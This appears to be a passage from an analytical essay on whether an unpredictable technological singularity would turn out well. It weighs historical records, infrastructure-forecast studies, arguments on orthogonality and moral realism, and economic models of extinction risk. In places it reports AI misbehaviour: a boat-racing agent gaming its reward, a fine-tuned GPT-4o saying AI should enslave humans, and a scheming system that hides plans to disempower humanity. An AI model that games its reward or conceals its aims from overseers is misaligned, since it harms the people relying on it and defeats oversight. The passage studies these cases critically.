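In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom also warned against taking comfort from the Earth's long survival, since observers can only find themselves in places that have escaped destruction. To avoid this problem, they used the date the Earth formed. If disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculated that such disasters strike a planet at most about once in a billion years. Their limit covers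 only disasters from outside, so it provides no reassurance about technology.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the supposed bias disappears once people count their own survival as evidence. For example, there might be 1,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of a catastrophe is 50%, and 1,000 safer ones, where it is 10%. On either kind, a species has a 10% chance of surviving a catastrophe. On the dangerous planets, 500 species would have no catastrophe and 50 would live through one, so 550 would survive. On the safer planets, 900 would have none and 10 would live through one, so 910 would survive. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet she is on should therefore put the chance that it is a safer one at about 62%, up from 50%.

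Survivors on dangerous planets tend to see too few catastrophes in their past, but a survivor is also less likely to be on a dangerous planet. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out over a long record, so the frequency people observe is a good guide to the true one, just as it is for someone tossing a coin of unknown bias. *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar conclusion through a thought experiment in which catastrophes never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently green. People who still see a blue sky could make the same argument that their past misleads them, even though no catastrophe could have stopped them from existing.

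If Thomas is right, humanity's survival so far is some evidence that past inventions did not carry a high risk of extinction. Had each of a hundred inventions carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would have been about one in 38,000. But at 1% each, it would have been about 37%, so the record is quite compatible with smaller risks.

Selection bias affects the historical examples used to argue that unforeseen changes turn out well. People mention fire and printing, which lasted because they were useful, and rarely mention asbestos insulation or the radium tonics that some doctors recommended in the 1920s.

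### Harms that people could repair

People have sometimes had to fix problems that technology caused. From about 1930, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed ideal for refrigerators because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974, two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The layer is now recovering, though recovery over Antarctica will probably take until the 2060s.

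Repairs of this kind make inventions look safer than they were. Suppose that 30% of radical inventions do serious harm that nobody foresaw, and that people repair the harm in 90% of those cases. Only 3% of the inventions then end badly, so the past success rate is 97%. If the next invention is just as likely to do serious harm but the harm can't be repaired, its chance of turning out well is 70%.

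An existential catastrophe leaves no chance of repair by definition. A singularity might also move too fast for the usual process, which took decades for ozone and nearly a century for leaded petrol. In each of these cases, moreover, people were still the most capable agents around when the harm became obvious. The gases had no interest in staying in use. (The companies that made them did, and this slowed things down.)

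One possible reason for optimism is that superintelligent systems may notice and repair damage much faster than people do, but only if their goals lead them to.

### Who gets the gains

In 1793 Eli Whitney built the cotton gin, a machine that separated cotton fibre from its seeds. It made cotton profitable across much of the American South, which increased the demand for slaves. One might have expected the opposite, because the machine replaced slow work that enslaved people had largely done by hand. The country's enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, and slaveholders and traders forced around a million people to move to the new cotton lands. Buyers around the world got cheap cloth, but the people who picked the cotton did not share the gains, and many died before abolition in 1865.

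Even if the cotton gin did more good than harm in total over two centuries, most of the people it harmed had good reason to wish that Whitney had failed. Alexander's succession of species has the same problem, because the disappearance of the Neanderthals looks like a good outcome mainly to the people who now live on their land.

Earlier inventions hurt some people and helped others, so a rising average could at least show that people as a whole were better off. After a singularity, nearly everyone might lose while a few owners or the machines themselves did well. Historical averages for humanity don't help predict who would gain and who would lose.

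### Do surprises favour people?

A dispute about dams, railways and bridges is the closest researchers have come to testing systematically whether unforeseen changes turn out well. The economist Albert Hirschman started the dispute in 1967 with a book about eleven development projects financed by the World Bank. He noticed that planners underestimate the difficulties they will face. He thought this was fortunate because they also underestimate their ability to solve problems, so they would never begin if they foresaw only the difficulties. He called this the Hiding Hand, a play on Adam Smith's invisible hand.

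Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* retells Hirschman's main example, the Karnaphuli paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after the mill opened, 85% of the bamboo it depended on flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from elsewhere in the country, used timber and looked for faster-growing species. The mill survived, with a more varied supply than anyone had planned. Hirschman called his principle "speculative", but also wrote that people "typically" take on new tasks in this way.

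Hirschman's eleven projects can't show what is typical. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) compares forecast and actual costs and benefits for 2,062 large infrastructure projects from 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. The forecasts are those planners had when they decided to build, and benefits are measured by first-year use, such as the number of passengers on a railway. If Hirschman was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs do.

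On average, costs were 39% higher than forecast and benefits were 10% lower. Dams cost nearly twice as much as planned, and railways attracted about a third fewer passengers than forecast. If planners forecast \$1.50 of benefits for every dollar of cost, a project that matched both averages would return about 97 cents per dollar spent. Planners didn't seem to learn from these errors, since cost overruns showed no clear trend over the decades.

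Figures for both costs and benefits were available for only 327 of the projects. In 22% of these, benefits exceeded their forecast by more than costs exceeded theirs, which Flyvbjerg and Sunstein call the benevolent Hiding Hand. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, where costs were 45% over forecast and benefits were 90% over. They call the other 78% malevolent, which is harsh, because their definition would include a project that went exactly to plan, or one that fell short of a very high benefit forecast but was still well worth building.

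*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) finds that a few spectacular successes did not make up for many disappointments. In roughly 80% of investments, extra benefits did not cover extra costs, and these net losses outweighed the net gains from the rest.

Hirschman's defenders replied in 2018. Lepenies, in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, faulted the statistical method rather than Hirschman's principle. Room, in *The Hiding Hand*, accepted that Hirschman had argued his case poorly but saw value in his approach. Ika, in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objected that the test left out unintended effects and what happened over the rest of a project's life. In a sample of 161 World Bank projects, Ika found the Hiding Hand in about 13% and its malevolent opposite in about 3%.

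Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, answered that Ika had relied on supervisors' memories of how well their projects had gone. The supervisors used a seven-point scale on which Ika counted 4 to 7 as success, so a person ticking boxes at random would have reported success 57% of the time. Flyvbjerg also cited a review of transport projects which found that wider effects, where they are positive, typically add only 10–20% to the benefits. Adding 20% to his own average would bring benefits to 8% above forecast, but costs were 39% above forecast. He agreed that the Hiding Hand exists, in about a fifth of projects. He pointed out that Ika, too, called the Karnaphuli mill a disastrous failure in the end.

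*A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) later measured benefits over a much longer period, estimating the value of electricity from 43 dams over forty years. Of these dams, 33% went well over budget but were still worth more than they cost, and 21% went over budget and weren't. The first group gained about \$11.3 billion, while the second lost about \$2.3 billion. Including the dams that stayed roughly on budget, about three quarters were worth building.

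These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein test whether a project did better than its planners expected, while the dam study tests whether it was worth having. A project can disappoint its planners and still be good. The bridge premise requires only good outcomes, so the finding that most surprises are unpleasant doesn't refute it. But that finding does count against the idea that unforeseen changes tend to benefit people.

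Part of the disappointment may also come from how governments choose projects. They build the ones with the most favourable forecasts, which are often the forecasts that err most in the project's favour. People who choose among visions of the future by how attractive they sound should expect to be disappointed for the same reason.

Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins caution that ingenuity may have rescued so many of the dams in the study because the forecasting was good, since the World Bank assesses its projects more carefully than most lenders do. Poorly assessed projects might have turned out badly. If that explanation is right, surprises turn out well when people have planned carefully.

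### What the record can show about a singularity

Infrastructure is a distant comparison for a singularity, and it could mislead in either direction. A failed railway costs money but leaves the rest of the country intact, while a successful invention can have wider effects much larger than its direct benefits. The printing press might have looked like a failed project in financial terms, because Gutenberg lost much of his printing equipment to a creditor in 1455.

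Fire, printing and electricity are closer to superintelligence in importance, but they differ from it in the ways that probably explain why they turned out well. Thomas thinks the historical record is a sound guide to asteroids and volcanoes, which will go on working as they always have. But he observes that researchers have little evidence to use when a catastrophe would be of a new kind.

Let $s$ be the probability that a singularity would resemble past inventions in the respects that matter, let $h$ be the share of those inventions that turned out well, and let $u$ be the probability of a good outcome if the resemblance fails. Then

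$$P(\text{good}) = s h + (1-s)u.$$

If the record is very favourable, with $h = 95\%$, and $s$ is 60%, the chance of a good outcome is 89% when $u$ is 80% and 61% when $u$ is 10%. With $s$ at 20%, those chances fall to 83% and 27%. More research on the history of printing could improve the estimate of $h$, but $s$ and $u$ depend on what superintelligent systems would aim at and whether people could still correct them.

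## Does more intelligence or knowledge tend to make outcomes good?

Some optimists think they have a good reason to expect superintelligent systems to aim at the right things, which would make arguments about the printing press unnecessary. Nobody can predict the world after a singularity because minds more intelligent than ours will shape it, using knowledge that nobody has yet. These optimists hold that intelligence and knowledge are themselves forces for good. If they are right, the same intelligence and knowledge that make the future unpredictable also make it better.

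This bridge premise has two versions. One is that a sufficiently intelligent mind discovers what is right and does it. The other is that growing knowledge solves problems, no matter who does the thinking.

### From intelligence to goodness

A superintelligence would be moral simply because it was intelligent if all of these claims were true:

- Some acts and outcomes really are better than others, whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers call this *moral realism*.
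- A superintelligence would find out which ones.
- Finding out would move it to act accordingly.

Yudkowsky relied on all three claims in 1998 and gave up the last in his retraction. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it are true, should give all three together about a 51% chance. A superintelligence could also behave well for some other reason, such as good training, so the remaining 49% isn't the probability of disaster.

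An argument that more intelligence leads to good outcomes can reasonably start from moral realism. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards it, while 26% leaned the other way. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths with mathematical ones. If both are real in the same sense, there is a decent chance that people and AI systems will agree about morality, much as two civilisations that had never met would agree that 7 is a prime number. The paper also points out that people can break moral laws but not physical ones. This is a problem for the comparison because an agent can know a moral law and ignore it.

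The claim about discovery is also fairly plausible. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people can ask whether their own goals are sensible, so a mind that surpasses people at every kind of thinking should be able to as well. They are responding to Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Such a mind should be able to see that its project isn't worthwhile. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, citing research on psychopaths' cognitive deficits.

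Thorstad likewise sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would have a primitive grasp of morality or of instructions. He asked GPT-4o whether it would just collect the keys in a game about opening chests with them. It answered that this would be a poor strategy given the game's objective.

Still, a clever mind has less to guide it in ethics than in mathematics. A computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody has a similar check for moral principles. Philosophers mostly test them by how well they fit with each other and with firm judgements about particular cases. A very intelligent mind would be good at removing contradictions, but a bad set of principles may contain none. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

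### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Even a superintelligence that knew all moral truths might not act on them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis, that nearly every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible "in principle". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

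Bostrom's thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a superintelligence might have a desire strong enough to override them, might never acquire them, or might work so differently from a human mind that it had nothing like beliefs and desires.

Dung uses this to answer Müller and Cannon. The paperclip maker might write the best ethics papers in the world and know exactly what it ought to do. It can also reconsider its goal, but giving that goal up would mean fewer paperclips, so by its own standards it has no reason to change it.

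People sometimes change what they ultimately want, and a superintelligence might too. Dung suggests that the deepest human goals may be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of, though hunger strikers come close. His better reply is that today's AI systems may get their goals in a way that has little to do with reasoning. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever earns a numerical reward, which the developers define separately. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that skilfully circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of real tasks with just any reward. If they couldn't, a system with general ability could have only some goals.

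In 2018, the mathematician Olle Häggström set out a cleverer way to connect knowledge with action. *Moral internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If moral internalism and moral realism are both true, and a superintelligence knows the moral truths, it seems that the superintelligence must be motivated to do right.

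In the 2020 survey, 41% of the specialists leaned towards internalism and 45% against. Taken with the figures for realism, this means that between about 7% and 41% of them held both views. If the two were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. (The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is true, but it does suggest that nobody should treat this combination as settled.)

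Dung's main objection is that internalism wouldn't help even if everyone accepted it. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. A strict internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would say that the professor's remarks about right and wrong aren't sincere moral judgements, because they lack the motivation that sincere ones carry. Similarly, defining vegetarians as people who avoid meat doesn't stop anyone from eating it. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that its statement wasn't a sincere moral judgement.

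### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, makes a more ambitious attempt, starting from premises that Bostrom accepts. The goal "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. Nor does it specify whether clips still count if nobody could ever use them, because all the paper and people have gone into making more clips. No programmer could answer all such questions in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.

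Petersen argues that people can learn final goals. The objection is that a learner needs some standard for telling better answers from worse, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. But when Scrooge comes to value warm company over money, we think he has learned something, though he had no precise definition of happiness to check his answer against. People fill in vague goals by making them fit with their other goals and with what they know about the world. Petersen expects a superintelligence to look for the same kind of coherence.

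He then argues that coherence extends over time. He borrows the character Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense cares about all pain except pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. But she knows she will care when Tuesday comes and will cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent planner cooperates with its future self instead. Software can copy, merge and rewrite itself, so for a superintelligence there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, and it will treat all of them as continuing the same purposes.

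Petersen himself adds that this line also extends into the past. The machine's designers built it for some purpose, and earlier people had influenced them. To learn its own goal, the machine will therefore try to make sense of its designers' goals, and then of everybody's. He suggests that working out goals that cohere with the goals of all creatures "plausibly just is ethical reasoning."

The backward step is the hardest to accept. A planner has reason to want its successors to share its goals, because they will carry them out, but it has no similar reason to adopt the goals of whatever produced it. For example, natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, yet people who understand this still use contraception.

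Petersen puts the chance that his conclusion is right, and superintelligences will automatically be ethical, at about 30%. His summary of the argument has six steps, so that figure corresponds to an average confidence of about 82% in each. He also admits that his argument doesn't apply to a goal simple enough to program exactly. He writes that "we would still be in serious trouble" if someone specified a paperclip down to its alloy and dimensions and that was enough to get a superintelligence going.

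Developers' practice since then partly supports his view. They don't write their models' goals as definitions, and the models have to learn what people mean. But training largely shapes the models' goals, and nothing guarantees that these will be the goals that coherent moral reasoning would reach.

### Possible in principle

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build machines with general intelligence, thinks the orthogonality thesis is the wrong thing to worry about. The thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. In *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a long review of Bostrom's work, he argues that many things are possible in principle but extremely unlikely. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a completely different object. He thinks the important question is which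 goals are likely in the minds that people will actually build and teach.

He is right that the thesis doesn't give a probability, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it does. The thesis implies that we can't conclude a system is good just because it is very intelligent, but it doesn't support concluding that the system is bad either. Concluding that it is bad requires a claim about training, as pessimists who rely on the rarity of good goals also found.

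Another of Goertzel's arguments against the paperclip maker is that, if superintelligences competed for power, the winners might be those willing to build successors quite unlike themselves. A system that insisted on preserving its goal would have fewer designs to choose from. This gives us reason to doubt that one fixed goal would dominate the future, but it doesn't show that the winners would treat people well, and Goertzel says nobody knows how they would behave.

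*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values completely. In living things the two evolved together, and what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But an owl's intelligence is tied to values in this way, and those values still lead it to kill mice. Even if a superintelligence's abilities and values have to develop together, the values could still be its own rather than ours.

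A more practical hope is that a system would benefit from treating people well. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways in which greater intelligence might lead to better treatment of people: a system might find cooperation useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each either insufficient or unlikely unless someone deliberately designs for it. Cooperation, for instance, is useful only while the other side has something to offer or can retaliate. Bostrom describes a slightly more robust version, in which an agent makes keeping its promises one of its final goals so that others will trust it enough to trade, though it would have to do this while it still needed the trade.

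### Good for whom?

Even if this scepticism is mistaken and a superintelligence does whatever is morally best, people might not like the result. *Against Coercion* accepts that such a system would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. Dung says in a footnote that a superintelligence might even cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and that people probably ought not to resist in that case.

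People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. An AI that gave animal suffering nearly as much weight as human suffering might end this immediately, which most people would find inconvenient but not catastrophic. An AI that cared only about the total amount of happiness might go further and replace humans with beings that could enjoy more of it using the same resources. People disagree about whether morality requires either of these, and the argument that more intelligence leads to good outcomes implies that they should leave the decision to the AI.

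So concluding that humanity will do well requires a fourth claim, that what is morally best is also good for people. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true falls from 51% with three claims to 41% with four.

If all four claims are true, the optimist has a very good argument, and unpredictability plays no part in it.

### Popper on knowledge and prediction

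Arguments about growing knowledge give unpredictability more to do. The philosopher Karl Popper claimed in 1957 to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the future course of human history. His target was *historicism*, by which he meant theories that claim to have found the laws or rhythms of history and to foretell its next stages. According to Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he had worked out his main criticisms by 1935, but at that time thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. The later argument runs like this:

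1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on the second line. Popper reasons that if people could work out today what they will discover tomorrow, they would have discovered it today. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation but could not have known what later generations would learn about growing food and managing land.

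Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that the argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now, just as a student doesn't know the answers to the exam questions she can't answer. That doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that there will be plenty of surprises, but as a reasonable guess from experience, not as a matter of logic.

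The article's more relevant objection is that even if Popper is right that nobody can foresee all the important developments, people might foresee some of them, and a Marxist could still be right that capitalism is doomed. Early in the twentieth century, some people correctly predicted television without any idea how to build one. Popper agreed that some social prediction is possible. McDonough reports that he accepted that economists could say what would happen under specified conditions. So his argument supports weak unpredictability.

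Popper's argument applies to optimistic forecasts as well as pessimistic ones. He attacked optimistic historicists such as Hegel and Marx along with pessimistic ones such as Plato and Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West*. An optimist who uses his argument to dismiss forecasts of doom can't also claim to know that history is heading somewhere good.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. McDonough remarks that Marx told capitalists what they needed to fix by publishing his account of how capitalism would fail. A persuasive warning about superintelligence may likewise lead people to prevent the disaster it describes, but only if someone is willing to issue it and others are willing to act on it.

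### Hayek's case for freedom

In *The Case for Freedom* (1960), an essay published by the Foundation for Economic Education, the economist Friedrich Hayek defends liberty on the grounds that each person knows very little and nobody can tell who knows best. If anyone knew everything that affects people's welfare, including what they will want later, he argues, there would be little reason to leave people free. Because nobody does, a society does well to let many people try different things and keep what works. It can't limit freedom to the uses it knows will be beneficial, because the most valuable uses are often those nobody foresaw.

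In Hayek's argument, unpredictability is a reason to prefer freedom to central planning, but not directly a reason to expect a happy future. He writes that favourable accidents "usually do not just happen" and that freedom brings "merely a high probability of a net gain on balance", with serious failure possible even for the majority.

His reasons for expecting a gain depend on conditions that a singularity might remove. He thinks nobody should be in charge of everybody else, because the gap in knowledge between the wisest and the most ignorant people is small compared with all the knowledge a civilisation uses. The gap between a superintelligence and people might be large. He also relies on competition between groups that try different ways of living, and his worst case is a single agency with the power to stop others from trying, which is what one dominant superintelligence would be.

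Hayek's process corrects mistakes more harshly than his admirers sometimes suggest. He writes that "the decline of the groups that have adhered to the 'wrong' beliefs," rather than individual wisdom, finally decides between good and bad values. Humanity can learn from a group's decline as long as other groups survive, but the process can't correct a fatal mistake that everyone makes at once.

### Deutsch and the pessimism of forecasts

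The physicist David Deutsch, who draws heavily on Popper, argues that forecasts of the far future lean towards pessimism because people can foresee problems but not solutions that depend on ideas nobody has had. He gives the example of overpopulation in *The Bright Side*, an excerpt from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Forecasters can calculate how much each additional person will need to live at today's standard, but not what that person's ideas will contribute, so a forecast that counts only the needs will be too pessimistic.

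Elsewhere in the book, Deutsch recalls that the physicist Albert Michelson said in 1894 that the fundamental laws of physics were firmly established and that new discoveries were very unlikely to replace them. Relativity and quantum theory followed within a few decades. Michelson's claim is a good example of failing to imagine a discovery, but a weaker example of pessimism, because the physics he didn't foresee led to nuclear weapons as well as transistors and medical scanners.

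That example suggests that the argument leaves out new dangers, which people also fail to foresee. Suppose a forecaster adds up the dangers she can think of and gets a 20% chance of catastrophe this century, but solutions nobody has thought of will remove three quarters of that risk, leaving 5%. If unforeseen dangers add 2 percentage points, the true risk is about 7% and her forecast was much too pessimistic. If they add 25 points, the true risk is about 30% and her forecast was too optimistic. Deutsch's argument supports the reduction to 5%, but it includes no estimate of how much risk new dangers will add.

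A forecaster can also correct for a bias once she knows about it. Someone whose trains always arrive ten minutes later than he expects should start expecting them ten minutes later. After that, he no longer has reason to think they will be later than he expects. Similarly, if forecasts are too gloomy, people should make them less gloomy, but they need evidence about past forecasts to know by how much.

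Deutsch's optimism is more careful than the slogans people make of it. He calls it "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". He argues that if the laws of physics allow people to cure a disease, only not knowing how can prevent a cure, and that whenever people try to improve things and fail, it is because they "did not know enough, in time." He tells the story of a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. During that year, any one of several unlikely events could save him. The king might die, or the prisoner might escape or think of something the king would like even better.

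Deutsch is right that many unlikely ways out can together make escape likely, but he counts only the ways out. With fifty independent ways out, each with a 2% chance of working, the prisoner has about a 64% chance that at least one will work. Fifty independent ways of destroying a civilisation, each with a 2% chance, also give about a 64% chance that at least one will destroy it.

He also says that an optimist expects new knowledge to bring progress, "including its unforeseeable consequences." This is the bridge premise. The belief that knowledge brings progress doesn't depend on unpredictability, so someone who held it could be just as optimistic about next century's discoveries if they already knew what all of them would be.

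### Dangers that come with knowledge

Nielsen, who had argued against Vinge's opaque wall in 1998, later doubted whether he should work on science at all. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), he argues that a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. He asks whether people will one day find a *recipe for ruin*, a simple, cheap set of instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to catastrophically harm humanity.

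Nobody knows of one today. But before physicists understood the atomic nucleus, it would have sounded absurd that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city if brought together in the right way. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War and an expert on explosives, said the atomic bomb would never go off. More recently, researchers accidentally made the mousepox virus far deadlier.

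Nielsen thinks that people will probably discover recipes for ruin eventually if science carries on under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He admits that this is partly a scientist's intuition. He suggests that physicists and chemists tend to share it because they have a feeling for how much is hidden in matter, while economists tend not to share it. A superintelligence that obeyed its users perfectly wouldn't remove the danger, since one of the users might be a doomsday cult.

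Talk of a technological singularity began with von Neumann, who made much the same point in a 1955 essay on whether humanity could survive technology. He wrote that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them. He still had some hope, since people had come through similar tests before, and he thought they would need patience, flexibility and intelligence to do so again.

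Deutsch could reply that knowledge can solve every such danger, and he may well be right, but the solution must also come "in time", as he says himself. Suppose that science produces a serious new danger every 20 years and that people take 10 years to develop a defence. The average number of dangers without a defence is then 0.5. If superintelligence leads to a new danger every two years and also cuts the time for a defence to one year, the average stays at 0.5. But people can't build vaccine factories or agree on treaties as fast as a computer can think. If a defence still takes five years, the average rises to 2.5.

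Deutsch himself guesses that several earlier societies had periods of science and open criticism that soon ended, and that only the present Enlightenment has lasted. Other societies survived to start again. People can use knowledge to repair the damage it has caused, as they have with the ozone layer, but only if some people who can use it survive.

### Conduct and capability in AI systems

Experiments on AI systems offer a small test of whether good conduct comes with intelligence, and one from 2025 suggests that training matters more.

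Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. When they asked it about other things, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave users dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned in this way, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class.

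Training the model in a narrow bad habit also made its behaviour worse in areas unrelated to code. Its intelligence did not prevent this. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and less capable model, barely showed the effect on the same questions, so greater capability may even have helped the bad behaviour spread. More hopefully, if a model's behaviour in different areas is linked in this way, training it well in some areas might also improve its behaviour in others.

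The experiment is evidence that intelligence alone does not guarantee good conduct, at least at GPT-4o's level. Moral insight might arrive only with much greater intelligence, and experiments on present models cannot rule this out. They also cannot show that a superintelligence would behave badly, since developers might learn to train one well.

Good behaviour in tests would also be weaker evidence about a superintelligence, for the reason Byrnes gave about systems clever enough to scheme. Thorstad observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by announcing its plans.

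## Is going ahead a good bet when the outcome cannot be predicted?

A gamble can be worth taking even if it will probably fail. So an optimist who can't show that the singularity will go well might still argue that building superintelligence is worth the risk. Cowen's advice to take the plunge is an argument of this kind. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how large the possible gains and losses are, and on what will happen if people hold back.

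### When a wider spread of outcomes helps

Suppose a project's result follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $s$, so the result has about a two-thirds chance of falling within $s$ of zero. If the project becomes less predictable, $s$ grows. Very good and very bad results both become more likely, but the average stays at zero. Someone who has to accept whatever happens therefore gains nothing on average from the extra uncertainty.

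But suppose this person can abandon the project at no cost if it goes badly. The losses then become zeros, the gains stay as they were, and the average result is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4s.$$

If $s$ is 10, the average is a gain of about 4, and if $s$ is 100, it is about 40. Start-up investors rely on this because they can lose no more than they put in, and one big success can pay for many failures.

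Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, built much of his 2012 book *Antifragile* on the idea of *convex* payoffs, in which a surprise in one direction brings a larger gain than the loss from an equal surprise in the other. Things with convex payoffs benefit from disorder. In a 2015 essay for the think tank IEET, the sociologist Steve Fuller uses Taleb's idea to argue that people should treat existential risk as an opportunity. Fuller thinks a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. He recommends imagining that some disasters have already happened and redesigning the world so that people can carry on. As an example, he suggests that the internet came from the American military's interest in keeping scientists in touch after an attack.

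This advice makes some sense for disasters that leave survivors, though Fuller admits that those who die may not see the change as an improvement. It doesn't help with extinction, because nobody would be left to abandon the project. Someone who bore all the losses and got none of the gains would lose $0.4s$ on average, so greater uncertainty would make them worse off. Taleb himself treats ruin as a special case. In 2014 he and several colleagues argued for strict precaution wherever harm could be irreversible and system-wide, since people who keep taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. Taking a 1% risk 200 times leaves a 13% chance of survival.

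A gamble can also be convex for the people who take it but not for everyone else. A company's shareholders can lose only their investment, however much the public loses. Extinction would kill them too, but a selfish person counts only their own death among the eight billion. Binder (2021) finds in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger ones.

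### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Comparing abundance with extinction requires measuring both in the same units. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) does this in *The A.I. Dilemma* using the value people place on staying alive. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year people use it. He says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

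Judging by what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death, a year of life is worth about \$250,000 to them, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing it therefore costs about 6% of consumption. Growth of 10% is worth more than that, so people should use the AI, at least to begin with. But as they get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then costs as much as the growth brings in. In general, the stopping point is where

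$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption $c$, $g$ is the growth rate and $\delta$ is the yearly risk.

How soon people reach that point depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma = 1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. If $\gamma = 2$, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

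| $\gamma$ | Years of using the AI | Consumption rises by a factor of | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it costs 12% of consumption from the start, and people should never use the AI for any of the values of $\gamma$ shown here. Experts can't tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, but in the top row that difference determines whether people should use the AI for forty years or not at all.

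Jones's other model has a single risk of extinction, when people first adopt the AI, and he calculates the largest risk worth taking. With $\gamma = 2$ and growth of 10% a year, it is 4.9%. Even if the AI brought infinite consumption immediately, it would be only 7.1%, because wellbeing has a ceiling. On a scale where wellbeing today is 6 units a year, the ceiling is 7. Risking 6 units to gain 1 is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 14%, and ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring much of that gain anyway, which halves the figure. So Musk's abundance beyond anything people can conceive of may justify only slightly more risk than 10% growth does. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and notes that economists mostly assume that $\gamma$ is greater than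 1.

### Why longer lives change the answer

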